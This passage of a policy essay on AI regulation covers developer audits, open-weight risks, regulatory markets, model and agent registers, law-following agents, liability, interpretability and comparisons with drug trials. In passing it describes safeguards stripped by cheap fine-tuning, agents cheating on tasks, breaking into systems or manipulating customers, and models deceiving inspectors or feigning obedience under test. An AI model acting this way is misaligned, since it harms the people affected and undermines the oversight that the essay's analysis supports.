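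METR's work also shows that outsiders can assess a company, not just a model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents they used internally. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim, in an earlier report from February 2026, that the risk from its models automating research was very low.

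In the October review, METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from its public report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A law that only requires developers to publish reports may therefore leave readers too optimistic. An agency or auditor also needs confidential access, which METR has only as long as the companies agree.

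### When the weights are public

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them, so duties to monitor the model and respond to incidents lose most of their value. The developer may learn of misuse from news reports and be unable to do anything about it.

Users can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues used one graphics chip and less than $200 to retrain Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat so that it almost never refused harmful requests. Under EU guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs many millions of dollars. This threshold sensibly protects a small company that adapts a model to its own documents, but it also exempts someone who spends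 $200 to remove the safeguards.

Regulators could respond by moving the developer's duties to before release. The developer might have to test the model both in the form it plans to publish and as a hostile user would change it, with the refusals trained away. It might also have to offer the model through its own servers for some months before publishing it, while it can still correct mistakes. Both measures would help, but neither can deal with a danger that nobody notices until a year after release.

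Open weights also have advantages. Researchers can study the model without anyone's permission, hospitals can run it without sending records to another company, and a government can test it without relying on the developer's word. These benefits probably justify the loss of control if the worst a model could do is give bad legal advice, but probably not if it could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, because the release is irreversible. However, the best open models are now only months behind the best closed ones and mostly come from Chinese companies. A rule in California or Brussels may not stop those companies from publishing.

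### Licensed private regulators

Management-based rules leave companies to turn public goals into technical tests, and most agencies lack the expertise to check how well they do it. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose giving that work to government-licensed companies, which they call private regulators. The government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Each private regulator would devise its own tests and requirements, and every carmaker would have to buy one regulator's services. A private regulator could lose its licence if its customers missed the target.

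Using private regulators is meant to attract money and skilled people to inventing ways to check AI. The regulators would compete on cost and convenience but not on how safe their customers had to be, because the government would set the safety requirements. The government would also have fewer organisations to oversee. In Hadfield and Clark's example, it might watch five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies.

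Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a private regulator that wants customers may help them cheat, and that a government may neglect its own oversight. They cite the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which they blame the aviation authority's underfunded oversight. Both had ties to the AI industry when they wrote, Hadfield as an adviser to OpenAI and Clark as a founder of Anthropic.

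A market for private regulators may also have too few customers, a serious problem at the frontier. If six developers shared three private regulators equally, each regulator would have two customers, and losing one would cost it half its income. That would make it harder to fail a customer's model. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues in reply that a private regulator caught doing its job badly would lose all its customers at once. But that threat works only if the government is likely to catch it.

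It is doubtful that a government could judge private regulators by their results when the harms are rare catastrophes. A government can count car accidents, but if a private regulator had ten customers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, it would go a century on average before the first one. Until then, its record would look the same as that of a private regulator whose customers were perfectly safe. The government would have to judge the quality of the regulator's tests, which requires the expertise the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary. Regulatory markets therefore look more promising for hiring software, where there are many firms and plenty of results to measure, than for the most dangerous models.

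Under the White House accord, the companies will buy auditors' services, as in a regulatory market, but the auditors do not have to obtain a licence or meet a target set by the government. Hadfield and Clark rely on those two requirements to keep private regulators honest in their scheme.

### Registering models and agents

A government needs to know which models exist before it can decide what to regulate. Hadfield proposes that developers register their most advanced models before offering them in a country. They would disclose the compute, the data, the number of parameters, the tests they had run and any risks they knew about. The government would keep this information confidential, and developers would not have to meet any safety standard to register. China already registers algorithms and chatbots.

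Unusually, business customers would have to check the register, much as employers must check that a new employee has permission to work. A foreign developer that failed to register would then lose its lawful customers, even if no agency could fine it. If one developer discovered a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, the government could also suspend registrations to halt the commercial use of similar models within hours, provided that customers' software checked the register automatically.

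An off switch is easier to design than to use. If hospitals and banks depend on a model, suspending it could quickly do more damage than the fault would have, so officials will hesitate. A government could also suspend a model to punish a developer it disliked. Courts would have to be able to review each suspension quickly, and important users would need a fallback. Officials would also face the old problem of deciding which changes make a model "new". Hadfield does not think her scheme needs to cover most open models, because they were much smaller than the frontier ones, but this reasoning is out of date. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own computers could easily skip the check.

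Hadfield also wants a register for AI agents. An agent might soon sign contracts, hire people and set prices for days without its user's involvement. If it cheats a supplier, the supplier needs to know whom to sue. States solved a similar problem for companies by making each one register an address where courts can deliver legal papers. An agent's entry could name a person or company that is responsible for it. Hadfield thinks the law may eventually have to let agents own property and be sued themselves, as companies can. Agents would then also have to hold assets or insurance to pay what they owe.

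Registration would work best for agents that trade, because the other party can refuse to deal with an unregistered one. It would be much less useful against an agent that attacks computer networks, because its targets can't check its registration before it attacks. A register would also need a rule for what counts as one agent, since a program can start 200 copies of itself and close them the same day. Registering the person or company responsible, and giving each copy a number that leads back to that entry, would probably be enough for most lawsuits. Revoking the entry would make it unlawful for banks and suppliers to do business with the copies, though it would not stop them from running.

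## Rules on the behaviour of the systems themselves

A behavioural rule limits what an AI system may do, whoever trained it and however much compute that took. It addresses harm more directly than a spending threshold or a register can, but somebody has to find out how the system behaves, either before people use it or afterwards. Governments, courts and companies have tried or proposed four kinds:

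- A performance standard, tested before release. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which ministers are still putting into effect, a car may drive itself on public roads only with government authorisation. The aim is for such cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.
- A ban on certain uses or traits. Texas's HB 1709 would have banned social scoring by AI, among other uses. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would outlaw AI with certain abilities, whatever anyone used it for.
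- Liability for harm after the fact. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about a discount.
- A duty addressed to the AI system itself. No legislature appears to have enacted one, but OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's own rules for its models, tells them to obey applicable laws.

### Banned uses and banned traits

HB 1709, which a Texas legislator filed in December 2024, is an example of use-based regulation, which can restrict a model for one purpose but not for another. Besides its bans, the bill would have put duties of care on companies that make or use AI for important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. A company using the same model to suggest recipes would have had almost no duties. Use-based regulation suits harms like unfair hiring, which a small, cheap model can cause as easily as a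 large one.

The bill did not pass. A narrower Texas law, HB 149, has applied since January 2026 and mostly forbids people to develop or deploy AI with certain intentions, such as encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating. Unequal effects alone do not prove an intent to discriminate under this law. The hiring model that recommended 52 per cent of group A and 28 per cent of group B would very probably put an Illinois employer in breach of Illinois law, but those figures alone would not show a breach of HB 149, because nobody meant to produce them.

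Use-based rules work best when a person chooses the use in advance. An agent told to increase sales picks its own methods, and it may start manipulating customers even though nobody at the company chose that use. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee most of its uses, so the duty to comply tends to fall on the business that applies the model, which may be a small firm that knows very little about the model.

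A ban on traits avoids this problem because it applies regardless of how a system is used. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar covers both superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. Congress has not passed it, and in November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

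A ban on systems with a certain trait makes sense if the mere existence of such a system is dangerous, for instance because it might escape from its developer. But many traits are matters of degree. Developers already have models write much of their code, so a law against self-improvement would have to specify how much a model may contribute to building its successor. Failing to find a trait in an inspection also doesn't show that it is absent, especially if the model can recognise a test. Banning precursor traits gives the authority earlier warning, but it also forbids some harmless systems.

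### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a law allows a model to give a dangerous answer at most once in 1,000 requests, and a tester sends it n requests without getting a single one. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a result this clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any p above about 3/n. For any higher p, the chance of n clean trials would be less than 5 per cent. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 3,000 clean trials support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 trials and nothing stronger, while a claim of at most one in a million needs about three million clean trials.

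Even that may not be enough for a service that gets 100 million requests a day. To support a claim that it gives no more than one dangerous answer a day, a tester would need 300 million trials without a dangerous answer, equal to three days of requests. Monitoring a model in use therefore yields far more evidence than most tests can, but by then the public is exposed to any dangerous answers it gives.

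Rare road accidents raise the same difficulty. In recent years, about 1.2 people have died in the United States for every 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred test cars each covering 100,000 miles a year would take 25 years to drive that far. Regulators therefore have to rely partly on simulations and on lesser incidents, such as hard braking, that they hope are correlated with fatal crashes.

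The cost of testing depends on the length of the task. If one question to a chatbot costs a cent, three million trials cost $30,000, which any large developer can afford. If each trial is an agent's job that costs $10 to run, the same number of trials costs $30 million, and the developer may have to repeat them after retraining the model.

A requirement of no failures also rejects many good models. A model that fails once in 3,000 requests has a third of the permitted failure rate of 1 in 1,000, yet it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To pass 95 per cent of the time, it would have to fail less than once in about 58,000 requests. Developers will want to retake the test, and an agency that allows this has to count the attempts, because a model whose failure rate is just above the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing a single test but a 64 per cent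 chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

This arithmetic assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is in a language that the testers left out, and the model fails on a tenth of those. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit of one in a million, but three million trials in other languages would reveal none of these failures.

Knowing where failures occur can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. If a model gives dangerous answers only to hostile requests, and 1 in 1,000 requests is hostile, then an overall failure rate of one in a million means a rate of 1 in 1,000 among hostile requests. The tester needs only 3,000 trials without a dangerous answer, provided that the trials resemble what hostile users will try. This condition is hard to meet because an attacker can search for one wording that works and then use it every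 time.

Testing for common failures takes fewer trials than testing for rare ones, but it can still take more than an employer has. With 500 applicants in each group, the hiring model's gap of 24 percentage points has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is precise enough to show that the model breaks a five-point limit. To measure a gap to within one point, the tester would need roughly 18,000 applicants in each group. A vendor with many customers might have that many, but few employers would.

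### Comparing models

Tests can also compare models. In an invented example, an agency runs five models as agents through 25 scenarios and finds that they cheat on their tasks 1, 4, 8, 50 and 60 per cent of the time. If the same company made the models with the 8 and 60 per cent rates, a regulator who knew only the maker could not tell which of the two cheats more.

A rule that allowed agents to cheat in no more than, say, 10 per cent of runs would clearly separate the models at the two ends of this list. The smaller differences are harder to interpret. If the agency ran 25 scenarios equally often, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would have a rate of 4 per cent, and repeating any of those scenarios a thousand more times would not show how the model behaves in a new one. The gap between 4 and 8 per cent could quite possibly come from the choice of scenarios.

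An average can also hide unreliability, because it does not show whether a model would get the same question right twice.

Two models can be equally accurate on average but differ in how consistently they answer. Suppose both are right 97 per cent of the time, but one always fails the same 3 questions in every 100, while the other has a 3 per cent chance of failing any question each time it is asked. If a tester asks every question ten times, the first model gets 97 per cent of them right on all ten tries, and the second only about 74 per cent.

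It isn't obvious whether a regulator should prefer the steady model or the erratic one. Engineers can find the steady model's errors and guard against them, but in hiring those errors would fall on the same applicants at every employer that used the model. The erratic model might reject an applicant on Monday and recommend the same person on Tuesday. A performance standard that sets only an average allows both problems, so it should also set limits for performance across repeated trials and for the groups of people who fare worst.

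### Agents that refuse to break the law

Performance standards need someone to list the forbidden behaviour, and no list will cover everything an agent might try. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) suggests using existing law as the list. It says agents in high-stakes settings should refuse illegal acts even when their principal, the person or organisation they work for, orders them. The paper calls an agent that would carry out such orders an "AI henchman".

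O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about governments using AI agents. An official told to fabricate evidence may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, but an agent trained only to please its principal has neither reason to refuse. Suing afterwards is a weak remedy because legal immunities protect many officials and public bodies. They therefore propose testing whether agents obey the law before a government deploys them. They are much less sure about requiring approval before private companies deploy agents, because this could hold back innovation and restrict personal liberty.

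Earlier writers on law-abiding machines mostly imagined programmers translating a few rules into code. Models can now read statutes and cases directly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. However, an agent that can find the relevant law may still not follow it.

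Developers already train models to follow values the developers choose. O'Keefe and colleagues think the law has a better claim to be obeyed than those values, because in a republic elected representatives make it and courts settle what it means. A commenter on *Law Following AI 1*, O'Keefe's 2022 post on the idea, objected that an AI that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway, but that depends on whose preferences it follows, since a fraudster prefers an agent that helps with fraud.

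Laws impose duties on persons, and an AI agent is not a legal person, so at present it has no duties to break. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares this problem to telling cows to follow the law. One solution is a legal fiction under which an agent "breaks the law" if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. California's SB 53 uses this device when it refers to models whose conduct would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

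O'Keefe would prefer to impose actual duties on agents without giving them any rights. His best reason is that agents may soon do things no human can, such as copying themselves, erasing their own memory or dealing with hundreds of people at once. A jury would struggle to decide whether a human who did such things would have acted illegally. The fiction also cannot support laws written only for AI. If a legislature forbade agents to erase the record of their own actions, it would make no sense to ask whether a human had broken that law.

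### Intent

Many offences require a state of mind. Fraud, for example, generally requires that someone knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. If AI agents have no states of mind, they cannot commit such offences, however much harm they do.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts cannot read human minds either, and infer intent from evidence. A court could treat an agent as knowing whatever someone had typed into it, and could examine its instructions, training and written reasoning. The written reasoning is not always reliable evidence. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, similarly propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, and keep that question separate from whether the system is a legal person.

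Another option is to drop the mental element. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a version of deceptive business practice in which an agent commits the offence by making a false statement that a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected to cause harm. An agent would be guilty if it invented a safety certificate, but not if it repeated a supplier's convincing lie.

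This answer seems good for designing and testing agents, where the concern is whether customers hear false claims. It is less satisfying as a basis for blame, but deciding that a company should not sell an agent does not require settling whether the agent is wicked.

### Whose law, and how strictly

A recruiter in Texas might use a model on a server in Ireland to reject an applicant in Illinois. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, list several places whose law might apply, including those of the server, the developer, the user and the people affected. They suggest giving agents up-to-date legal databases for each jurisdiction and testing whether the agents pick the right jurisdiction. Lawyers have long-established rules for deciding which law applies, so this is mostly a practical difficulty. But if one country orders a company to keep a record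 and another orders it to delete that record, a database can't resolve the conflict, and the agent should stop and ask.

Where the law is unclear, an agent could predict what a court would decide. O'Keefe and colleagues add that it must not count on bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon, although all of these could affect the verdict. Some limits on governments never come before a court, so there would be no ruling to predict. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that this approach could concentrate power, because if every agent followed the latest ruling, one trial judge could change the behaviour of millions of them overnight.

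Strict obedience to the law also causes problems. People routinely break minor laws, and legislators often expect them to. Hardly anyone would want a car to refuse to exceed the speed limit on the way to a hospital. The workshop proceedings describe an agent that might learn that men commit more violent crimes than women, and so refuse a man's request that it would have accepted from a woman. In trying to prevent an illegal act, the agent might break the law against sex discrimination.

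### Unjust laws

Kolt and colleagues say that a well-designed AI system clearly must not carry out laws that support genocide or slavery, but they are less certain about, for example, a tax that falls mainly on a minority with no political power. Letting agents choose which laws to obey would weaken the principle that the law applies equally to everyone. Kolt and colleagues mention international human rights as a possible fallback, but someone would have to decide when a national law violates them. If the developer decides, the system again depends on values that a private company has chosen.

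*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) considers agents that enforce the law as well as obey it. Most states catch only some offenders because they have few police and officials. Agents could detect almost every breach, including illegal remarks in online conversations, which would leave little room for civil disobedience. A dictatorship that used agents for enforcement would also need far fewer officials willing to carry out its orders.

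O'Keefe and colleagues intend their proposal to protect against such abuses, because law-following agents would refuse a president's illegal order. Each argument is right about some countries. Law-following agents restrain a government that courts and a constitution already bind, but they restrain only the ruler's subjects where the ruler can rewrite the law at will. Even in the United States, the president has the authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require agents to reject the president's interpretation.

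### Lawful acts that do harm

Legislators wrote existing law for people and organisations, which are slow and limited in number. Kolt warns that agents may make very many decisions that are harmless individually but destructive together. Suppose a public office can answer 2,000 requests for information a month. If 50,000 agents each lawfully send one, the office will have a two-year backlog. An agent might also break the law in ways that people cannot easily detect.

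Kolt himself counters that the law has dealt for centuries with companies and governments, which are also more powerful than any individual, though he describes the law's record as mixed. In the example, the legislature could limit how many requests one person may send through agents, but that would require a new law, and somebody would have to notice the need for it.

An agent could also obey the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, considers the proposal legally workable but doubts that it avoids disputes about values, as O'Keefe and colleagues hoped, because an agent needs moral and social judgement to follow a law's purpose. This is partly right, but judges also look for a statute's purpose, and its text, earlier cases and the risk of being overruled leave them far less freedom than someone asked simply to do good.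 Kolt and colleagues want agents to use judges' methods. They also describe obedience to the law as a "lower bound", to which developers would have to add other safeguards.

### A duty without a punishment

Human agents can lose money or their freedom if they break the rules. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of someone authorised to spend $100 on sending a document who spends $150 instead. If the extra spending exceeds their authority, they owe their principal $50. Software has no wages to pay with, and the threat of prison can't deter it.

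Hernandez Delgado points out that the law already deals with some bodies that are not persons. Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts, which pool investors' money, have their own tax identity and separate assets. An AI agent could likewise have a fund set aside to pay fines and damages, and a regulator could withdraw its licence to use computing power.

These penalties would work mainly on people. The owner would want to keep the money they put into the fund, and would lose business when the agent stopped running. The agent itself would respond only if trained to, and training might equally teach it to appear obedient when tested. In a 2026 paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the economist Shruti Rajagopalan points out that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human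 officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such person behind it.

A duty on an agent therefore does little to deter it. Developers could still design to that duty, agencies could test against it, and courts could apply it, for instance by letting customers out of contracts that an agent obtained illegally. But rules for developers could achieve much the same, just as a building code sets standards for walls by regulating the builder. A duty on the agent itself might add a way to hold its owner liable when the owner has done nothing wrong.

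### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue for leaving the duties with people. They argue that today's AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, so a law that depends on intention might let anyone escape liability by using a program. They would judge the people and companies who design, deploy and use AI by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care, regardless of what any person or machine intended.

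Under one proposal for copyright, courts would ask whether an AI company has done enough to reduce the risk of infringement. If it has, its practices would count as fair use, and courts would not have to examine each output. This would be much cheaper than millions of lawsuits, but companies might take only the measures the safe harbour requires and stop looking for other problems.

The Air Canada case shows how simple this approach can be, since the tribunal did not have to determine what the airline's chatbot intended. The chatbot had told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which was against the airline's policy. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded the passenger about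 800 Canadian dollars.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also doubt that rules made for human agents suit software. They would use those rules as a list of harms to prevent by engineering, for instance through the interfaces that let one program place orders with another. If an agent orders a thousand pizzas by mistake, as some critics fear, the restaurant's ordering system can refuse the order until a person confirms it, whatever the agent intended.

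Ayres and Balkin's approach is better for most commercial harm, since there is nearly always a company to sue and courts already know how to apply the standards. It does less to restrain a government agency that is immune from lawsuits, and O'Keefe and colleagues have the stronger case there. The two proposals are compatible, and O'Keefe and colleagues present theirs as a complement to liability.

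### When nobody could foresee the act

Suppose an employer asks an AI agent to check a job applicant's references. The agent guesses the password to the email account of the applicant's former manager, reads the messages and includes trade secrets in its report, which costs the manager's company $2 million. Neither the employer nor the developer asked for this or expected it.

Under a negligence rule, the employer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. Suppose monitoring software costs $50,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $2 million loss by one percentage point, which saves $20,000 a year on average. The employer acted reasonably in not buying it, so the victim bears the loss. If the software costs $5,000, the employer was careless and pays.

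A harm doesn't have to be foreseeable in every detail, so a court would probably ask whether unauthorised access by an agent was a foreseeable kind of harm. That has been hard to deny since OpenAI's agents broke into other systems this summer. Each published incident makes it harder for the next company to claim it couldn't have foreseen a similar one, which is another reason to require developers to report incidents.

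Under strict liability, the employer pays for the harm however careful it was. It would still buy the monitoring software only if that cost less than it saved, so its precautions might not change. But it would have to weigh the harm that remains against the benefits of using the agent. If the agent saves $15,000 a year in staff time and causes $20,000 a year in expected harm, a careful employer will keep using it under negligence but stop under strict liability. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to look for unknown dangers, because ignorance is no defence. However, it may discourage companies from using agents whose benefits go largely to other people.

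Employers' liability falls between negligence and strict liability. The employer pays even if it was careful, but only if the employee committed a wrong. If the agent broke into an email account, that would count as a wrong. Passing on a forged reference that would have fooled any careful recruiter would not, although under strict liability the employer would still have to pay for the resulting harm.

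O'Keefe argues that this kind of liability requires agents to have real duties, since otherwise they cannot commit a wrong. A legislature could avoid this requirement by treating agents as if they had duties, a legal fiction he dislikes. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 2025 Rhode Island bill that would make developers of certain models pay for some harms if a human who behaved like the model would have committed a crime or a civil wrong such as negligence.

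Courts would then need a standard for judging whether an AI system behaved reasonably. One proposal in the workshop proceedings is to call a system's conduct unreasonable if its injury rate is higher than the overall rate for humans and AI systems doing the same work. If the overall rate is 3 injuries in 10,000 jobs and the system's rate is 2, its conduct counts as reasonable, and the person it injured gets nothing. This test is sensible for deciding whether a system should stay on the market but poor for deciding who bears the cost of a particular accident. Under another proposal, the more reasonably the AI system behaved, the less care its developer would have to show.

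It is also unclear who the "employer" of an agent is, because a developer trains it and a customer directs it, whereas a company does both for its human staff. Britain handles this problem for self-driving cars by requiring the insurer to pay the victim when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, without anyone having to prove fault. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. A similar rule for commercial agents would make the company that assigned the task pay first, because the victim can find it, and let that company claim against the developer if the fault lay in the model.

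Such a rule should cover compensation but not criminal guilt. If a recruiter innocently asks an agent for references and the agent commits a crime, it would be unjust to convict the recruiter. Requiring the recruiter's company to pay compensation is much easier to defend, since the company gained from using the agent and could have bought insurance.

Making a company pay for damage works only if it has the money. If a firm with $1 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 million in damage, the expected harm is $1 million. The firm can lose no more than its assets, so its expected loss is at most $10,000, and it has little financial reason to spend more than that on safety. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could tell safe agents from dangerous ones and charge accordingly. But in cybersecurity, insurance does not seem to have led firms to protect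 themselves better, as O'Keefe and colleagues note in the workshop proceedings.

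## Opaque systems and the comparison with medicines

Insurers need to tell dangerous agents from safe ones if they want to charge more for the dangerous ones, and agencies and courts need to make the same distinction. People often say this is hard because AI is a "black box", a phrase that covers several problems, some much easier to solve than others. All of them are forms of opacity, which means that an observer either cannot see a system's inner workings or can see them but not understand them.

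### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources. Companies and governments keep some systems secret. Most people can't read code, so a published program is still opaque to them. And machine learning can produce systems so complex that even their makers can't follow how the systems reach a result.

The hiring model could be opaque in all of these ways. If its vendor won't tell an agency what data it used, the agency needs the power to demand disclosure. If the vendor hands everything over but the agency is staffed by lawyers, the agency has to train them or hire engineers. But if the vendor's own engineers cannot explain a score, neither disclosure nor training will help.

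Suppose the vendor published all ten million of the model's internal numbers. Anyone could feed in an application and recompute its score of 41, but they would learn only that the arithmetic comes to 41. Usually no single number stands for the applicant's experience or postcode, and most of the numbers contribute a little to every score. Burrell made the same point with a small network that reads handwritten digits. A person might recognise a 7 by its horizontal bar and slanting stroke, but the network does not divide the task into parts that a person would recognise, even though every number in it can be inspected. The problem is worse in larger models. Meta has published all 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, and reading them at one per second would take almost 13,000 years.

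The remedies for complexity are research, which tries to explain what happens inside the system, and testing, which measures behaviour without explaining it. Both are easier with access to the model, so disclosure helps outsiders do them.

Before accepting a company's claim that nobody can explain its system's score, a regulator should find out whether the claim is true or the company is using it to keep a secret. A company that is telling the truth can still hand over its training data, its test results and a copy of the model.

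### What interpretability can tell a regulator

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to identify which signals and components inside a network produce a given behaviour. They typically record the network's internal signals while it processes many examples and look for a pattern that correlates with a particular concept. They then suppress the pattern and check whether the output changes.

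Suppose researchers found a pattern in the hiring model that tracks northern addresses, and that suppressing it cut the gap between the two groups from 24 percentage points to 9. They would have good evidence that the model relies on where applicants live, and the developer would know what to fix. They would also know that the remaining 9 points come from something they have not found.

Researchers can identify a single pattern in a system without understanding the whole system. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that researchers have identified signals for factual knowledge and for sentiment, but that fully understanding agents on long tasks is far beyond current methods. It describes narrower targets as more promising, such as the mechanisms that make a model follow harmful instructions or suppress oversight.

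Regulators would most like to know that a dangerous mechanism is absent. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), showing this is a largely unsolved problem, even for models whose weights are public. Researchers can show that a model has a mechanism for deceiving inspectors by finding it and checking that the model deceives less when they suppress it. But if they find nothing, the model may still have such a mechanism, because they may have looked for the wrong pattern.

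Some laws already require explanations without defining what counts as one. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the businesses using them to interpret the output, but *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) reports that, according to the accompanying guidance, the Act is unclear about how much transparency that takes. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was more specific in 2023, saying that a lender that refused credit because of someone's spending habits had to state which habits. A lender using a complex model might need interpretability research to identify them, or could switch to a simpler model.

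For agents, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* predicts that compliance will depend more on reconstructing what information the agent received, which tools it used, who approved its steps and what happened. That seems right, because investigators can check such a record against other evidence much more easily than they can check an agent's written account of its reasons. Interpretability is already useful for finding out why a system failed a test, but it is not yet good enough to replace testing.

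### The argument from medicines

Where nobody can explain a system, people who want to use it often compare it to a medicine:

1. Regulators approve medicines whose mechanism nobody knows, if trials show that they do more good than harm.
2. An opaque AI system is in the same position, because people can measure its effects without being able to explain them.
3. So regulators can approve AI systems in the same way.

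The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell in the country, is the usual model. Andrew Tutt's article "An FDA for Algorithms", quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), compares the complex drugs the agency vets to black-box algorithms.

The claim about medicines is true. Tecfidera, a capsule for multiple sclerosis, has been sold in the United States since 2013. According to its official label, reproduced in Biogen's *Tecfidera Capsule*, the mechanism by which it works against the disease "is unknown". Laboratory studies have shown that it activates a pathway involved in cells' response to a kind of chemical stress, but they have not shown that this is why patients improve.

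The evidence that they improve comes mainly from two trials. In one, researchers randomly assigned 1,234 patients to take the drug twice a day, the drug three times a day, or a placebo, for up to two years. Neither the patients nor their doctors were supposed to know who was taking what. Of the patients taking the drug twice a day, 27 per cent had a relapse within two years, compared with 46 per cent of those on the placebo, so about one patient was spared a relapse for every five treated. Three doses a day worked no better than two, which helped to settle the dose even though no one understood the mechanism.

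The trial results were less consistent for disability. In the first trial, it worsened in 16 per cent of patients on the twice-daily dose and 27 per cent on placebo. In the second, the figures were 13 and 17 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A regulator can therefore be fairly sure that Tecfidera prevents relapses, but less sure that it slows disability.

The trials also missed the risk of a rare brain infection called PML. In November 2014 the FDA (2014) warned that a patient taking Tecfidera had died of it. The patient had taken the drug for four years, twice as long as the main trials lasted. Only 769 patients took the approved dose in those trials, and a harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 46 per cent chance of not appearing in a group of that size.

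Some knowledge of the mechanism helped at this point. The patient who died had had very few lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, for three and a half years, and later cases mostly followed the same pattern. The label now tells doctors to count these cells before treatment, after six months and then every six to twelve months, and to consider interrupting treatment if the count stays very low. EMA's *Updated recommendations to minimise the risk of the rare brain infection PML* gives European doctors new advice for the same purpose. Choosing these precautions required knowing roughly how the drug could lead to an infection, but not how it treats multiple sclerosis. An AI developer that has no idea how its system might cause harm will have trouble choosing what to monitor.

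The comparison also implies stricter requirements for AI developers than people who make it may intend. A drug company has to show that its product works, usually in controlled trials, before selling it. AI Now observes that AI policy has concentrated on harms and seldom asks for evidence of benefits, which is needed to judge whether the benefits are worth the risks. It also cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who points out that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, regulators can accept medicines that are not fully understood and still push companies to learn how they work.

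### A trial of AI in breast screening

Regulators and hospitals can already judge some opaque AI systems as they judge medicines, in randomised trials. The best example is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast-cancer screening, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. In the other group, AI software helped determine whether one or two radiologists should read each scan, and marked suspicious areas for them. The trial did not require anyone to explain why the software rated a particular scan as suspicious.

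Software can find more cancers without helping patients, because some of the extra ones would never have made anyone ill. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is about 82 cases against 93, based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

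The difference could be due to chance, so the results do not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The trial aimed only to show that AI did not raise their rate by more than 20 per cent. The estimated ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is just below the limit of 1.20, so the software passed.

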